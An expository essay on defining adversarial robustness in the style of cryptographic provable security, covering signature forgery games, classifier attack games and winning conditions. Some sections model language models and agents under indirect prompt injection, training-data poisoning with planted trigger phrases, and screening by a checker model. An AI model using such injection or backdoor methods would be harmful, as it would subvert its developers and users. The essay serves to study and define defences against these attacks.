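# Provable-security definitions of adversarial robustness: what they would require

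## How cryptography defines and proves security

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, usually after learning from labelled examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a classifier mislabel it. For example, an image classifier may correctly label a photograph of a cat, which the computer stores as a grid of numbers from 0 to 255. An attacker who shifts each number by at most 8, in a carefully computed pattern, can often change the label to "toaster" while a person still sees the same cat. The limit of 8 is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make, measured by a stated distance (here, the biggest shift in any one number). Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep labelling inputs correctly when such an attacker alters them.

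Researchers usually measure robustness by attacking a classifier and counting its failures, but a cleverer attacker might cause more. Cryptographers faced the same problem with ciphers and signatures, and since the 1980s they have addressed it with provable security. They state exactly what an attacker may do and what counts as a win. Then they prove that any attacker who wins could also solve a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In their MIT course *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan (2026) propose applying this method to machine learning and list adversarial examples among the threats.

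### The parts of a claim

*Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) lists four components of a provable-security claim: a description of the protocol, definitions, assumptions and the proof. A slightly finer division is more useful here.

- A specification of honest behaviour. The designer writes down which programs make up the system and what they do when nobody interferes.
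- A security game. This is a precisely described interaction between a challenger, who sets up the system, and an attacker, with a rule for when the attacker wins. The game also fixes the attacker's access. If the attacker can submit questions to some part of the system without seeing inside it, cryptographers call that part an oracle.
- A bound on the attacker's resources, usually its running time. An attacker with unlimited time could simply try every key. (Certified robustness, a proof that no change within a stated distance alters a given classifier's output on a given input, needs no such bound.)
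- A security parameter, such as the length of a key, that the defender can raise to make attacks much costlier while honest use stays cheap.
- A hardness assumption: an unproved statement that no efficient algorithm solves a certain problem on randomly drawn instances.
- A reduction, which is a procedure that turns any successful attacker into a solver of that problem.

A security definition bounds the attacker's resources but deliberately leaves its strategy unspecified. *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (Goldreich, 2006) argues that a designer can justify assumptions about what an attacker is able to compute, but never about what it will choose to do. The attacker acts after the design is complete and looks for whatever the designer failed to expect. The proof therefore has to work for every strategy within the resource bound, including those nobody has thought of yet.

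### The forgery game for digital signatures

A digital signature is a short tag that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a message and that anyone can check with the matching public key. *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest, 1988) gave the definition of signature security that cryptographers still treat as standard.

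The honest part consists of three algorithms. Key generation takes the security parameter k and produces a public key and a secret key. Signing takes a message and the secret key and produces a signature. Verification takes a message, a signature and the public key, and accepts or rejects; it must accept whatever the rightful signer produces. Written as a game, the definition runs like this:

1. The challenger generates a key pair, keeps the secret key and gives the attacker the public one.
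2. The attacker sends the challenger messages of its own choosing, one after another, and gets back a valid signature on each. It may pick every message in the light of all the signatures it has already seen.
3. The attacker outputs one message together with a supposed signature on it.
4. The attacker wins if verification accepts the pair and the challenger never signed that message in step 2.

Step 2 looks very generous to the attacker, but Goldwasser and colleagues defend it with the case of a notary public, who has to sign more or less any document a client brings in. The winning rule is generous too, because the forged message may be nonsense. They call this existential forgery and rank it as the mildest of four kinds of break. The other three are forging a signature on a message fixed in advance, forging signatures on any message at will, and recovering the secret key. A scheme that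 prevents existential forgery under the most permissive form of attack also prevents the other three.

No scheme can reduce the attacker's chance of winning to zero, since a random guess is occasionally right. Security instead requires that every attacker running in polynomial time (time that grows at most like some fixed power of k) wins with only negligible probability. Negligible means smaller than one over any polynomial in k, once k is large enough. For example, 2⁻ᵏ is negligible, but 1/k¹⁰ is not. The definition uses this threshold because attackers can try repeatedly. Albrecht's lecture slides, *Definitions!*, show that if one attempt succeeds with probability at most p, then the chance that at least one of m attempts succeeds is at most m·p. A polynomial number of attempts multiplied by a negligible probability is still negligible, so an efficient attacker cannot gain a non-negligible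 chance of winning just by repeating the attack.

The attacker's advantage is its chance of winning minus a stated baseline. In the forgery game the baseline is zero. In a game where the attacker must identify which of two messages a ciphertext encrypts, the baseline is one half, because random guessing wins half the time. A robustness definition will need a different baseline for a classifier that errs on ordinary inputs.

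Goldwasser and colleagues' hardness assumption is that factoring is hard on average. That is, they assume that if n is the product of two random k-bit primes of a certain form, any polynomial-time algorithm finds a factor of n with only negligible probability. The assumption must hold on average because a signer needs a key that is hard to break, not just a guarantee that such keys exist.

The reduction relies on two functions. The first, f₀, squares a number x modulo n, and the second, f₁, computes 4x² modulo n. Each changes the sign of its result if needed to bring it below n/2. A "claw" is a pair of numbers x and y in the functions' shared domain with f₀(x) = f₁(y). Anyone who finds a claw can factor n. For moduli of the chosen form, the two values can be equal only if x² and 4y² leave the same remainder modulo n, so n divides (x − 2y)(x + 2y). The domain is chosen so that n divides neither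 x − 2y nor x + 2y. The greatest common divisor of x + 2y and n is therefore a proper factor of n. With the toy modulus 21, the numbers 1 and 4 form a claw, because 1² = 1 and 4·4² = 64 both leave remainder 1. The greatest common divisor of 1 + 8 = 9 and 21 is 3, which is a factor of 21.

Goldwasser and colleagues build signatures from chains of these two functions and prove that anyone with an efficient forging algorithm could use it to factor one of the two moduli in the signer's public key.

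At the time, many people thought such a proof was impossible. A reduction uses the forger as a subroutine that supplies signatures, but in step 2 of the game the real signer supplies signatures too. It seemed that an attacker could therefore run the reduction with the signer in the forger's place, factor the modulus, and recover the secret key. Michael Rabin's 1979 scheme had this defect. Forging a signature on a given message was provably as hard as factoring for an attacker who only saw signatures on messages chosen by others, but an attacker who could choose the messages could recover the key. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this problem by putting a random value r into the public key. Their reduction chooses r itself and needs a forger that works for a fair share of all possible values of r, so the real signer, who only signs under one fixed r, cannot take the forger's place.

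### Asymptotic and concrete statements

All of this is asymptotic, meaning that it describes what happens as k grows and gives no figure for any particular key. UNCG's course handout *Formal Models for Cryptography* explains that once the key length is fixed, every attack takes a constant number of steps, even trying every key, so "polynomial time" no longer separates feasible attacks from infeasible ones.

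In a concrete security statement, no attacker running for at most t steps wins with advantage above ε, where t and ε are specific numbers. Albrecht's example is a generator of random-looking bits with a 128-bit secret key, where t is 2⁶⁴ and ε is 2⁻⁶⁴. An attacker who guesses 2⁶⁴ of the 2¹²⁸ possible keys finds the right one with probability 2⁻⁶⁴, so the claim is roughly that no attack does much better than guessing. For scale, Albrecht calculates that all the ARM processors made up to 2020, about 190 billion, would perform about 2¹⁰⁰ operations if they ran at 2 gigahertz for a hundred years.

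The claim must include both t and ε, because a claim that covered only attackers who succeed with certainty would not rule out a fast attack that works one time in three.

Concrete statements also show how much security a reduction loses. Suppose that solving the hard problem takes 2¹²⁸ steps per expected success, and that the reduction produces a solver that runs as long as the forger but succeeds 2⁴⁰ times less often. The proof then guarantees only that a forger needs at least 2⁸⁸ steps per expected forgery. An asymptotic theorem does not show such a loss if it grows polynomially. Koblitz and Menezes call the loss a tightness gap and give cases where it makes the guarantee meaningless at practical key sizes. Goldreich, a fierce critic of theirs, does not dispute that the numbers matter. He regards polynomial time as a convenient convention that the theory could do without, and regrets that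 people mistake it for the substance.

### What changed in the 1980s

According to Albrecht, whose account follows the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway's, cryptography before 1982 consisted of schemes and attacks. A designer published a scheme, and people gained confidence in it when clever people failed to break it.

Goldwasser and colleagues list ten earlier signature proposals besides the general trapdoor design, and the security record of these proposals is poor. Adi Shamir showed how to forge signatures in the Merkle-Hellman knapsack scheme from the public key alone. A 1984 scheme by Ong, Schnorr and Shamir is more instructive because it came with a proof that recovering the secret key was as hard as factoring. John Pollard found a way to forge signatures without recovering the key. The designers produced a cubic version, which Pollard also broke, and five other researchers then broke a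 third version. The theorem remained true, but it covered only key recovery, when the scheme also needed to prevent forgery.

In 1982 work published in a journal in 1984 as *Probabilistic Encryption*, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali first defined what an encryption scheme should achieve, then gave a scheme and proved by a reduction that it met the definition. Their definition, semantic security, requires that an efficient attacker learn nothing about a message from its ciphertext. Weaker definitions allow insecure schemes. Goldreich mentions the requirement that nobody be able to work out the secret key, which a "cipher" satisfies if it ignores the key and sends the message unchanged. Requiring that nobody recover the whole message permits a cipher that encrypts only half of it. Even one leaked bit can matter. The UNCG handout imagines an army whose only two orders, "attack" and "retreat",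 happen to be odd and even as binary numbers, so the last bit reveals the order.

### The dispute over what proofs are worth

A security proof covers only the attacks that its model describes. Neal Koblitz, a co-inventor of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes have been documenting the consequences of this limit since 2004. In *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2007), they argued that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics often has limited relevance to cryptography and frequently produces confusing and misleading papers.

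Bluetooth is probably the best example for critics of provable security. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published a rigorous security proof for one of the methods two Bluetooth devices use to agree on a secret key. Nine years later Eli Biham and Lior Neumann presented an attack that worked on all Bluetooth implementations, and one version of it gave the attacker the key in a quarter of attempts. The devices compare a short check value to detect tampering. In Lindell's model that value depended on the whole of each point the devices exchanged, but in the real protocol it depended on only one of the point's two coordinates, and the attack altered the other.

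TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, went through a similar cycle of schemes and breaks despite having security proofs. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that its way of combining encryption and authentication was secure, in a model that left out the padding added to messages. In 2003 other researchers exploited the padding. The designers changed the protocol, and a 2011 proof covered the new version on the condition that the receiver never reveals why it rejects a message. In 2013 researchers showed that an attacker could infer the reason from small differences in timing.

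The forgery game also misses some attacks. Suppose players in an online lottery sign their chosen numbers. Alice wins, and before she collects, Bob constructs a new key pair under which her signature on the winning number also verifies as his. This is not a forgery under the rule in step 4, because both the message and the signature are old. Some, but not all, schemes that satisfy the standard definition permit this attack. In 2015, a draft of the protocol that Let's Encrypt uses to issue website certificates was open to such an attack, but its developers fixed the flaw before deployment. Koblitz and Menezes (2011), in *Another Look at Security Definitions*, conclude that even elegant definitions fail to account for many types of attack.

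Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. Koblitz and Menezes tabulate ten notable examples, seven of them from the field's two leading conferences. An error in the proof for OAEP, a widely used padding scheme for encryption, went unnoticed for seven years. In *Formalization of Security*, Barthe (2026) cites subtle flaws in security analyses as one reason to use proof assistants, which are programs that check every step of an argument. These programs would catch a gap in the reasoning, but they would have caught the missing coordinate in Bluetooth only if somebody had put the real protocol into the model.

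An article by Koblitz in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* drew heated replies. *The Swift-Boating of Modern Cryptography*, a 2007 blog post, links to letters by Goldreich, Boaz Barak, Jonathan Katz and Krawczyk. Goldreich's essay has the most developed argument. He writes that the choice of what to prove set cryptography apart after the early 1980s more than the use of proofs did. When schemes that had been proved to satisfy bad definitions were broken, he argues, critics blamed the proofs when they should have blamed the definitions. In his view, intuition is no alternative because the attacker's intuition is the one that matters.

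That diagnosis fits TLS and the lottery well, and Bluetooth loosely. It is less help to a designer who must decide at publication whether a definition is adequate, since the Bluetooth discrepancy went unnoticed for nine years. The two sides also don't divide neatly into rigour and scepticism. Many proofs treat a hash function (a standard routine that scrambles data into a short string) as if its outputs were perfectly random. Koblitz and Menezes think this idealisation is fairly harmless because the only known failures are contrived, while Goldreich would like it abolished.

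Goldreich and Koblitz and Menezes disagree less about the value of a correct proof than their tone suggests. Koblitz and Menezes accept that such a proof forces designers to be precise and rules out whole categories of attack, so testers can focus on the assumptions and on whatever the model leaves out. Goldreich asks practitioners for clear goals, clear assumptions and a rigorous argument that the goals follow from the assumptions.

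## A security game for classifiers

The forgery game carries over to classifiers fairly directly. A trained classifier replaces the signer, and instead of forging a signature, the attacker tries to alter an input so that the classifier gets it wrong. According to the survey *SoK* (2024), Carlini and Wagner had described the search for adversarial examples as an optimisation problem. Gilmer and colleagues were among the first to describe it as a security game, and also considered which side moves first and whether play repeats. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) gives a version in the style of cryptography, with a bound on the attacker's computation.

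In their setting, a classification problem includes a distribution D, from which the challenger can draw labelled examples (x, y) at random. For handwritten digits, x would be an image and y the digit it shows. A learner L is a program that takes a batch of labelled examples and outputs a classifier h. Garg and colleagues measure changes to an input by Hamming distance, the number of positions where two inputs differ, though other distances would also work. The budget b is the largest number of positions the attacker may change. The security parameter n is the length of the input.

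### The game and its winning rule

1. The challenger draws m labelled examples independently from D and runs L on them to get a classifier h.
2. The challenger draws one fresh labelled example (x, y) from D and gives it to the attacker.
3. The attacker may submit inputs of its own to h and see the outputs, and it may draw more labelled examples from D. It then outputs an input x′.
4. The challenger checks whether the attacker has won. If x′ is the same as x, the attacker wins when h(x) ≠ y. If x′ differs from x, the attacker wins when x′ is within distance b of x, h(x′) ≠ y, and h(x′) ≠ ⋆.

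The classifier can abstain by returning ⋆ instead of a label. The rule compares h(x′) with y, the label of the original input, which assumes that changes within the budget don't alter the correct label. Other definitions use the true label of x′ instead, which is equivalent when that assumption holds.

The attacker outputs only one x′, but it can test candidates first. It knows y, can count the positions it has changed, and can query h on each candidate. Against a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input, it can therefore keep testing until a candidate works or its computation runs out. If the classifier uses fresh randomness on every call, though, a candidate that passed a test may fail the final check. The game in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) allows for such classifiers. It has a separate oracle for submitting candidate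 adversarial inputs, and the number of adversarial inputs is an adjustable parameter.

### Why abstention counts in two ways

Garg and colleagues count an attack as a failure if the classifier returns ⋆ on the altered input, because they treat the tampering as detected. This makes sense for a bank that can pass a suspicious cheque to a clerk, but less sense for a car. An attacker who makes the car's classifier abstain on every stop sign never wins the game, even though the car may drive through the junction without stopping. Garg and colleagues mention traffic signs as a case where a classifier has to output a label, and they prove a separate result for classifiers that cannot abstain.

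Abstaining on an unchanged input counts as an error. Suppose a classifier mislabels 2% of ordinary inputs and abstains on another 3%. Its ordinary error is 5%, because an honest user fails to get the right label in both cases. If abstention always counted for the defender, an attacker who changed nothing would win only 2% of games. If no attacker could do better, the classifier would appear to make fewer errors under attack than in normal use. Garg and colleagues avoid this by counting abstention for the defender only when the input has been changed. Under this rule, a defender gains nothing by abstaining on everything, because that classifier has an ordinary error of 100%.

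*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) handles false alarms with a separate requirement. The defender publishes a classifier, receives a batch of inputs, and either raises a flag or stays silent. It must stay silent on honest batches. On a batch from any attacker of limited size, it must raise the flag unless the classifier's error stays within seven times the bound on its ordinary error. The definition has no perturbation budget, so the attacker may send anything, but to win it must send inputs that cause errors and that the defender cannot tell from honest data. This is probably the better model for a service that receives inputs in bulk and has no "original" to compare them with. Garg and colleagues' game suits tampering with one particular image.

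### Adversarial risk and the baseline

The game so far yields a winning probability for a single attacker. Garg and colleagues define adversarial risk over a whole class of attackers 𝒜:

AdvRisk(L) = sup over A in 𝒜 of Pr[A wins]

The supremum is the winning probability of the best attacker in the class or, if no attacker is best, the limit that the attackers' winning probabilities approach. An attacker that returns x unchanged wins exactly when the classifier errs on x. If the class includes this attacker, adversarial risk is at least the ordinary error rate.

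The ordinary error rate is therefore the natural baseline for the attacker's advantage. A baseline of zero, as in the forgery game, would be useless because only a classifier that almost never made mistakes could meet it, and learned classifiers make mistakes more often than that.

The choice of 𝒜 determines which kind of robustness the definition expresses. If 𝒜 contains every attacker that stays within the budget, however long it runs, the definition expresses information-theoretic robustness, and low adversarial risk means that adversarial examples are absent or rare. For computational robustness, Garg and colleagues also limit the attackers to circuits of size s. A circuit is a fixed network of elementary operations, and its size is the number of operations. This restriction can only lower the risk. If it lowers the risk a lot, the classifier has adversarial examples that no efficient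 attacker can find. Garg and colleagues construct such a classifier with digital signatures.

Their definition of computational robustness reads as follows. A learner L is computationally robust with risk at most R(n), against attackers with budget b(n), if for every polynomial s(n) there is a negligible function negl(n) such that

AdvRisk(L) ≤ R(n) + negl(n)

where the class contains all attackers with budget b(n) and size at most s(n). A larger polynomial may come with a larger negligible function, but no polynomial amount of computation gains the attacker a noticeable advantage over R(n). The extra term is there because reductions usually produce one. The bound means little unless R(n) is close to the ordinary error rate, since every classifier satisfies it with R(n) = 1.

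Garg and colleagues regard the negligible term as a matter of style and accept a concrete bound in its place. Only the concrete form applies to an existing classifier, which has a fixed input size. For example, the claim could be that no circuit that uses at most 2⁸⁰ operations and changes at most 20 pixels wins more than 6% of games.

The probability in the definition also covers the draw of the training data, so a risk of 5% can mean two different things. Attackers may win one game in twenty against every classifier the learner produces, or one training run in twenty may produce a classifier that attackers always defeat, while the others never fail. The difference matters to somebody who trains once and uses the result for years. Garg and colleagues offer a variant that distinguishes these cases, modelled on the "probably approximately correct" framework of learning theory. It requires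 the learner to output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier whose computational risk is at most ε.

The supremum also includes circuits that nobody knows how to find. For one fixed classifier, some small circuit has the most effective all-purpose perturbation built in, even if finding that perturbation would take centuries. When the challenger trains a fresh classifier for each game, no circuit can have a perturbation built in that is tailored to that game's classifier. The definition for learners is therefore closer to what people mean by "nobody can find an attack".

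### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has an ordinary error of 5%, and an attacker wins 300 of 1,000 games. The attacker's estimated advantage is 30% − 5% = 25 percentage points. In about 50 of the 300 wins, the classifier was already wrong on x, so the attacker could win by returning x unchanged.

The standard error of a proportion q measured over N independent games is √(q(1 − q)/N). Here it is √(0.3 × 0.7/1000) ≈ 0.0145, or about 1.5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors to each side, so the attacker's true winning rate is probably between 27% and 33%, and its advantage between 22 and 28 points. The range for the advantage treats the 5% as exact, but if the 5% is estimated from a separate 1,000 examples, the standard error of the advantage rises to 1.6 points.

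That is more than enough to refute a claim that no such attacker wins more than 5% of games. If the claim were true, the attacker would win about 50 games on average, with a standard deviation of 7, but it won 300.

If the attacker had won only 50 games, that still would not have shown that the classifier is robust, because the experiment tried only one attacker in the class. Small advantages also take many games to detect. Distinguishing a winning rate of 5.1% from 5% by two standard errors takes about 190,000 games. An advantage of 2⁻⁶⁴ is far too small for any experiment to detect, so only a proof could establish a bound that tight.

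Strictly, 1,000 games also require 1,000 training runs, because the challenger trains a new classifier for each game. Experimenters normally train once and draw 1,000 test inputs. The definition also covers this practice, since Garg and colleagues allow a learner that always outputs the same classifier, but the result then applies only to that classifier and not to the training method.

### Why the challenger should be efficient

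In the worked example, the challenger could run the whole game on a computer, which affects how people can test a robustness claim. Naor, in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges*, ranks assumptions by how easily someone could show they are false. He imagines a designer publishing a challenge that an outsider can solve if the assumption is false, with a solution the designer can verify.

Naor sorts assumptions into three grades, mainly by how much computation it takes to set and check the challenge. Here ε is the assumption's upper bound on any attacker's success probability.

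| Grade | Cost to the verifier | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiently falsifiable | Grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε | Factoring: the verifier multiplies two primes |
| Falsifiable | May grow with 1/ε itself | RSA, a problem related to factoring |
| Somewhat falsifiable | May also grow with the attacker's running time, because the verifier may have to run the attacker | Unforgeability of signatures |

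Signatures get the lowest grade because the attacker chooses its messages as it goes along. Nobody can write down the queries and answers in advance, so the verifier has to run the attacker's program and answer its queries.

Garg and colleagues point out that their game gives a falsifiable notion of security provided that the learner runs in polynomial time and a polynomial-time program can draw examples from D, perhaps by picking a label and having a generative model produce a matching input. The challenger is then efficient too, because it only has to draw data, train, count changed positions, run h on x′ and compare the answer with y. Anyone claiming an attack can prove it by playing the game and winning noticeably more often than R(n). If no program can generate the data, a large enough pool of collected examples is enough to run the game.

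Garg and colleagues use "falsifiable" a little more loosely than Naor does. Their attacker chooses its queries to h, as a forger does, so the claim looks only somewhat falsifiable on Naor's scale. It would rank higher if the attacker could see the whole classifier, because the challenger could then publish h with a large batch of labelled test inputs, wait for somebody to send back altered versions, and count the wins. The batch would have to grow roughly with 1/ε², where ε is now the advantage to be detected, so the claim would probably reach the middle grade but not the top one.

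Naor finds a security proof interesting when the system's security is hard to falsify but the assumption behind it is efficiently falsifiable. A classifier whose robustness rested on the hardness of factoring would be a good example. A sceptic would not need to search for adversarial examples, because the long record of failed attempts to factor efficiently would be evidence that the classifier is robust.

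### A game for language models and agents

Garg and colleagues' game requires each input to have one correct label. This doesn't fit language models, since a prompt usually has many acceptable answers. A game from 2026 covers classifiers, language models and agents, which let a language model use tools such as an email client. It treats each system as an "AIOracle" with a learning phase and an inference phase.

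The learning phase has r rounds. In each, a procedure extracts training data from a "source", which stands for everything there is to know about the world, and a learning algorithm updates the model. In the inference phase, the model receives a prompt and a context and returns a result. The context contains the developer's instructions and any material that tools have fetched. A predicate φ, a yes-or-no rule, determines whether the result is valid for its prompt and context, meaning correct, useful and harmless.

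The baseline comes from a completeness game in which nobody interferes with the system:

1. The challenger runs all r rounds of learning.
2. An efficient algorithm B, which can read the source but not the model, chooses a prompt and a context.
3. The model returns a result, and the challenger applies φ to it.

The system is p-complete if, for every such B, the result is valid with probability at least p.

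The security game adds an attacker, who always chooses the prompt. A set of flags determines what else it may do:

- `see_model` lets it inspect the model, either after a given round of learning or when training is over.
- `inject_learn` lets it replace the training data in a given round.
- `inject_infer` lets it choose the context. Without this flag the context is empty.
- `black_box` lets it submit prompts and contexts to the finished model and read the results.

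For example, an attacker with `see_model` for the final round and `inject_infer` has white-box access to a model that somebody else trained honestly. The attacker writes both the prompt and the context, which is more control than many real attackers have. In an indirect prompt injection, for instance, an honest user asks for a summary of a web page and the attacker controls only the page. A system that is secure in the game is also secure against this weaker attacker.

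The attacker wins if the result violates φ and the win is not trivial. The attacker's advantage is its probability of winning minus (1 − p). The system is ε-secure for a given set of flags if no polynomial-time attacker has an advantage above ε.

This baseline resembles Garg and colleagues' error rate but can be much larger. They measure error on random draws from D, whereas completeness must hold for every efficient B, including one that searches for inputs the model gets wrong. B cannot see the model, but it can read the source, train a substitute model and construct inputs that fool the substitute. Such inputs often fool the original as well. If a classifier has a 5% error rate on random photographs but fails on 60% of the images B makes this way, 1 − p is at least 60%. An attacker who sees the weights and wins 90% of the time then has an advantage of at most 30 percentage points over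 this baseline, compared with 85 over the ordinary error rate. The 2026 definition measures what the flags add to an attack that anyone could carry out without seeing the model. When p = 0, every system counts as perfectly secure, so ε without p does not show how often a system fails.

The rule about trivial wins matters once the attacker can alter the training data. An attacker who rewrites the entire corpus can teach a model that Lyon is the capital of France, then win by asking it for the capital. No learning algorithm could prevent this, so the game has a second predicate, ψ, which is evaluated on the record of play and cancels such wins. If the attacker never touches training, ψ cancels nothing. Otherwise the designer has to decide which wins ψ should cancel, and this is hard. Suppose the attacker plants a few documents that make the model misbehave whenever it reads a certain phrase,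 and then sends the phrase. In one sense the model only learned what it was taught, but this is the attack a defender would most want to prevent.

### Combining a generator with a checker

Developers often use a second model to screen the first one's output, and the 2026 work includes a theorem about this arrangement. The goal φ is the conjunction of two criteria, for example "harmless" and "helpful". A generator proposes a result intended only to be helpful. A checker reads the prompt, context and proposed result, and accepts or rejects the result based only on harm. The user gets the result if the checker accepts it and an empty output otherwise.

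The theorem bounds the combined system's failure probability by the sum of its two parts' failure probabilities, both with and without an attacker. If the generator is valid by its own criterion with probability p₁ and the checker with probability p₂, the combination is complete with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. Suppose the generator fails 1% of the time without an attacker and attackers have an advantage of at most 2 percentage points against it, while the checker's figures are 2% and 3 points. The combined system then fails at most 3% of the time without an attacker and at most 1 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 8% with one.

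The proof is a reduction that turns an attacker on the combined system into two attackers, one on the generator alone and one on the checker alone. The generator attacker trains its own checker, runs the original attacker against the pair, and outputs the resulting prompt and context. The checker attacker works similarly but trains its own generator, because it must also give the checker a proposed result. Whenever the original attacker wins, at least one of the new attackers should win too, so the original attacker's probability of winning is at most the sum of theirs.

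The failures add because each part covers a different criterion. The theorem does not imply that the checker can make up for an unhelpful generator, or that combining two weak checkers produces a strong one.

The accounting also depends on how φ treats the empty output. If a generator's answers are always both helpful and harmful, and the checker never errs, each part meets its own criterion, yet the user receives only empty outputs. The bound on completeness then holds only if φ counts an empty output as valid. By contrast, in Garg and colleagues' game, a classifier that abstained on every ordinary input would have an error of 100%. A designer who uses the composition theorem should therefore separately measure how often the combined system refuses honest requests.

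### The predicate that judges outputs

Garg and colleagues' game requires a data distribution, a distance, a budget, a class of attackers and a decision on whether the classifier may abstain. These choices are difficult, but deciding who has won is easy, because the challenger compares h(x′) with the label y that it drew with the original example.

The 2026 game needs a source, a set of flags, ψ and above all φ, and its definition states that φ is not implementable. No program decides whether an arbitrary answer is correct, useful and harmless. People can judge individual answers, but they are slow and they disagree, so the challenger is no longer an efficient program. Naor's three grades exclude assumptions for which it is unclear whether the attacker has won, and a security claim about a general-purpose assistant is in much the same position. The checker in the composition theorem does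 not remove the difficulty, because it is a learned approximation to one half of φ, and measuring its errors requires φ.

A definition can also be so strict that no useful system meets it. The same 2026 work gives an example for the confidentiality of training data. In a common game, the attacker supplies all but one of the n training examples, plus two candidates for the last place. The challenger trains on one of the candidates, and the attacker must tell from the model which one it was. Suppose no attacker guesses correctly with probability above ½ + ε. If the labels in the training set of a cat and dog classifier are swapped one example at a time, each swap can change the probability of any particular answer by at most 2ε, so n swaps change it by at most 2nε. But after n swaps every label is reversed, and a classifier that learns from its data should reverse its answers, so the original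 classifier is right with probability at most ½ + nε. If ε is negligible and n is polynomial, this is hardly better than random guessing.

The conflict is less severe with concrete numbers. For 10,000 training examples and ε = 0.00001, the bound on accuracy is 60%, which would ruin the classifier. For ε = 0.0001, the bound is 150%, so it does not limit accuracy. The definition is impossible to satisfy because it demands negligible leakage about every training example, and in practice most training examples are not secret.

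When φ can't be implemented, a game can instead test for a narrower violation that a program can recognise. *AgentSecBench* (2026) does this for prompt injection. The challenger draws a random string as a marker, and the attacker adds text to an untrusted document asking the model to output the marker. The attacker succeeds if the marker appears in the model's answer, which a string search can check. If the marker has λ random bits, a model that hasn't been given it would output it with probability of about 2⁻λ per attempt, so the baseline success rate is practically zero. This predicate covers only one kind of failure, so an agent that emails a customer file to the attacker still passes the test if it doesn't output the marker.

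## What counts as a successful attack

In Garg and colleagues' game, the attacker wins if the classifier's answer differs from the label of the original input. Suppose the attacker adds a few pen strokes to a handwritten 3 and turns it into an 8. If the classifier answers "8", the attacker wins even though the answer is correct.

### Three winning conditions

Let c(x) be the true label of an input x, and h(x) the classifier's answer. Under each condition below, the attacker receives x and must output an x′ within distance b of it. The conditions differ in what else has to hold for a win. (Abstention works as before, so it is left out here.)

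- **Corrupted input:** h(x′) ≠ c(x). The answer differs from the original input's true label. Garg and colleagues use this condition.
- **Error region:** h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The answer differs from the altered input's own true label. The error region is the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and the attacker has to reach it.
- **Label-preserving:** c(x′) = c(x) and h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The alteration leaves the true label unchanged, and the classifier gets the altered input wrong.

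*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) compares the corrupted-input and error-region conditions with prediction change, another common condition, which requires only that h(x′) ≠ h(x). Prediction change needs no true labels, and certified robustness rules it out. But under this condition, a classifier that gives every input the same label counts as perfectly robust.

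The label-preserving condition comes from *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018), where a change counts only if a reference classifier, such as human vision, gives the same label before and after it. Diochnos and colleagues instead require the classifier's output h(x′) to differ from both true labels, c(x) and c(x′). The two definitions agree when there are only two possible labels but can differ when there are more. For example, if a 3 is changed into an 8 and the classifier answers "5", the attacker succeeds only under the definition of Diochnos and colleagues. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) also requires the true label to stay the same. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) adds the requirement that the classifier label the original input correctly.

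### Two test cases

The table applies the three conditions to the altered digit and to a cat photograph that the attacker shifts sideways by one pixel.

| Alteration | Classifier's answer | Corrupted input | Error region | Label-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 3 becomes an 8, within the budget | "8" | Win | No win | No win |
| A 3 becomes an 8, within the budget | "3" | No win | Win | No win |
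| A cat moves by one pixel, over the budget | "toaster" | No win | No win | No win |

For the digit, only the error-region condition counts an attack as successful exactly when the classifier is wrong. The corrupted-input condition does the opposite in both rows, counting the attack as successful when the classifier is right and as failed when it is wrong. The label-preserving condition never counts a correct answer as a successful attack, but it also doesn't count the error when the classifier misses a real change.

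*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) argues that making a classifier less sensitive to irrelevant changes can make it miss changes that alter the true label. Suppose a classifier gives the same answer everywhere within distance b of x, as most defences intend. If some x′ in that region has a different true label from x, the classifier must be wrong about at least one of them.

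The shifted photograph shows a different problem. No person would notice the shift, yet where a black edge meets a white background, some pixel values change by 255, far beyond a budget of 8. The classifier's answer is plainly wrong, and the attack meets the label requirements of all three conditions. It fails only because it exceeds the distance limit, so replacing one condition with another doesn't help.

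Diochnos and colleagues also consider a perfect classifier, one where h(x) = c(x) for every input. No attack on it can succeed under the error-region condition, but attacks can often succeed under the corrupted-input condition, because the classifier correctly labels inputs whose true label has changed.

The conditions can also give very different results for an ordinary, fairly accurate classifier. Diochnos and colleagues study a problem in which the inputs are random strings of bits and the true label is 1 exactly when certain bits are all 1. Suppose that five bits matter, but the classifier answers 1 only when those five and fifteen others are all 1. It errs on about 3% of inputs. To make it answer 1, the attacker has to turn every 0 among the twenty bits into a 1, which takes ten changes on average. A win under the corrupted-input condition therefore takes nearly ten changes on average.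 Reaching an input that the classifier gets wrong takes only 2.5 on average, because the attacker can set the five relevant bits to 1, which makes the true label 1 while the classifier almost always still answers 0.

A designer who used the corrupted-input condition would overestimate this classifier's distance from its errors by a factor of about four. According to Diochnos and colleagues, Find-S, a textbook learning algorithm, often produces classifiers like this one, which check too many bits. They recommend the error-region condition as the default.

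### Checkable verdicts and correct verdicts

The corrupted-input condition is easy to check, because the challenger already holds c(x). The error-region condition requires c(x′), which no dataset contains because the attacker has just created x′. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) calls the error-region definition typically unmeasurable for this reason, and uses corrupted inputs instead. The label-preserving condition has the same problem, since the challenger must find out whether c(x′) equals c(x).

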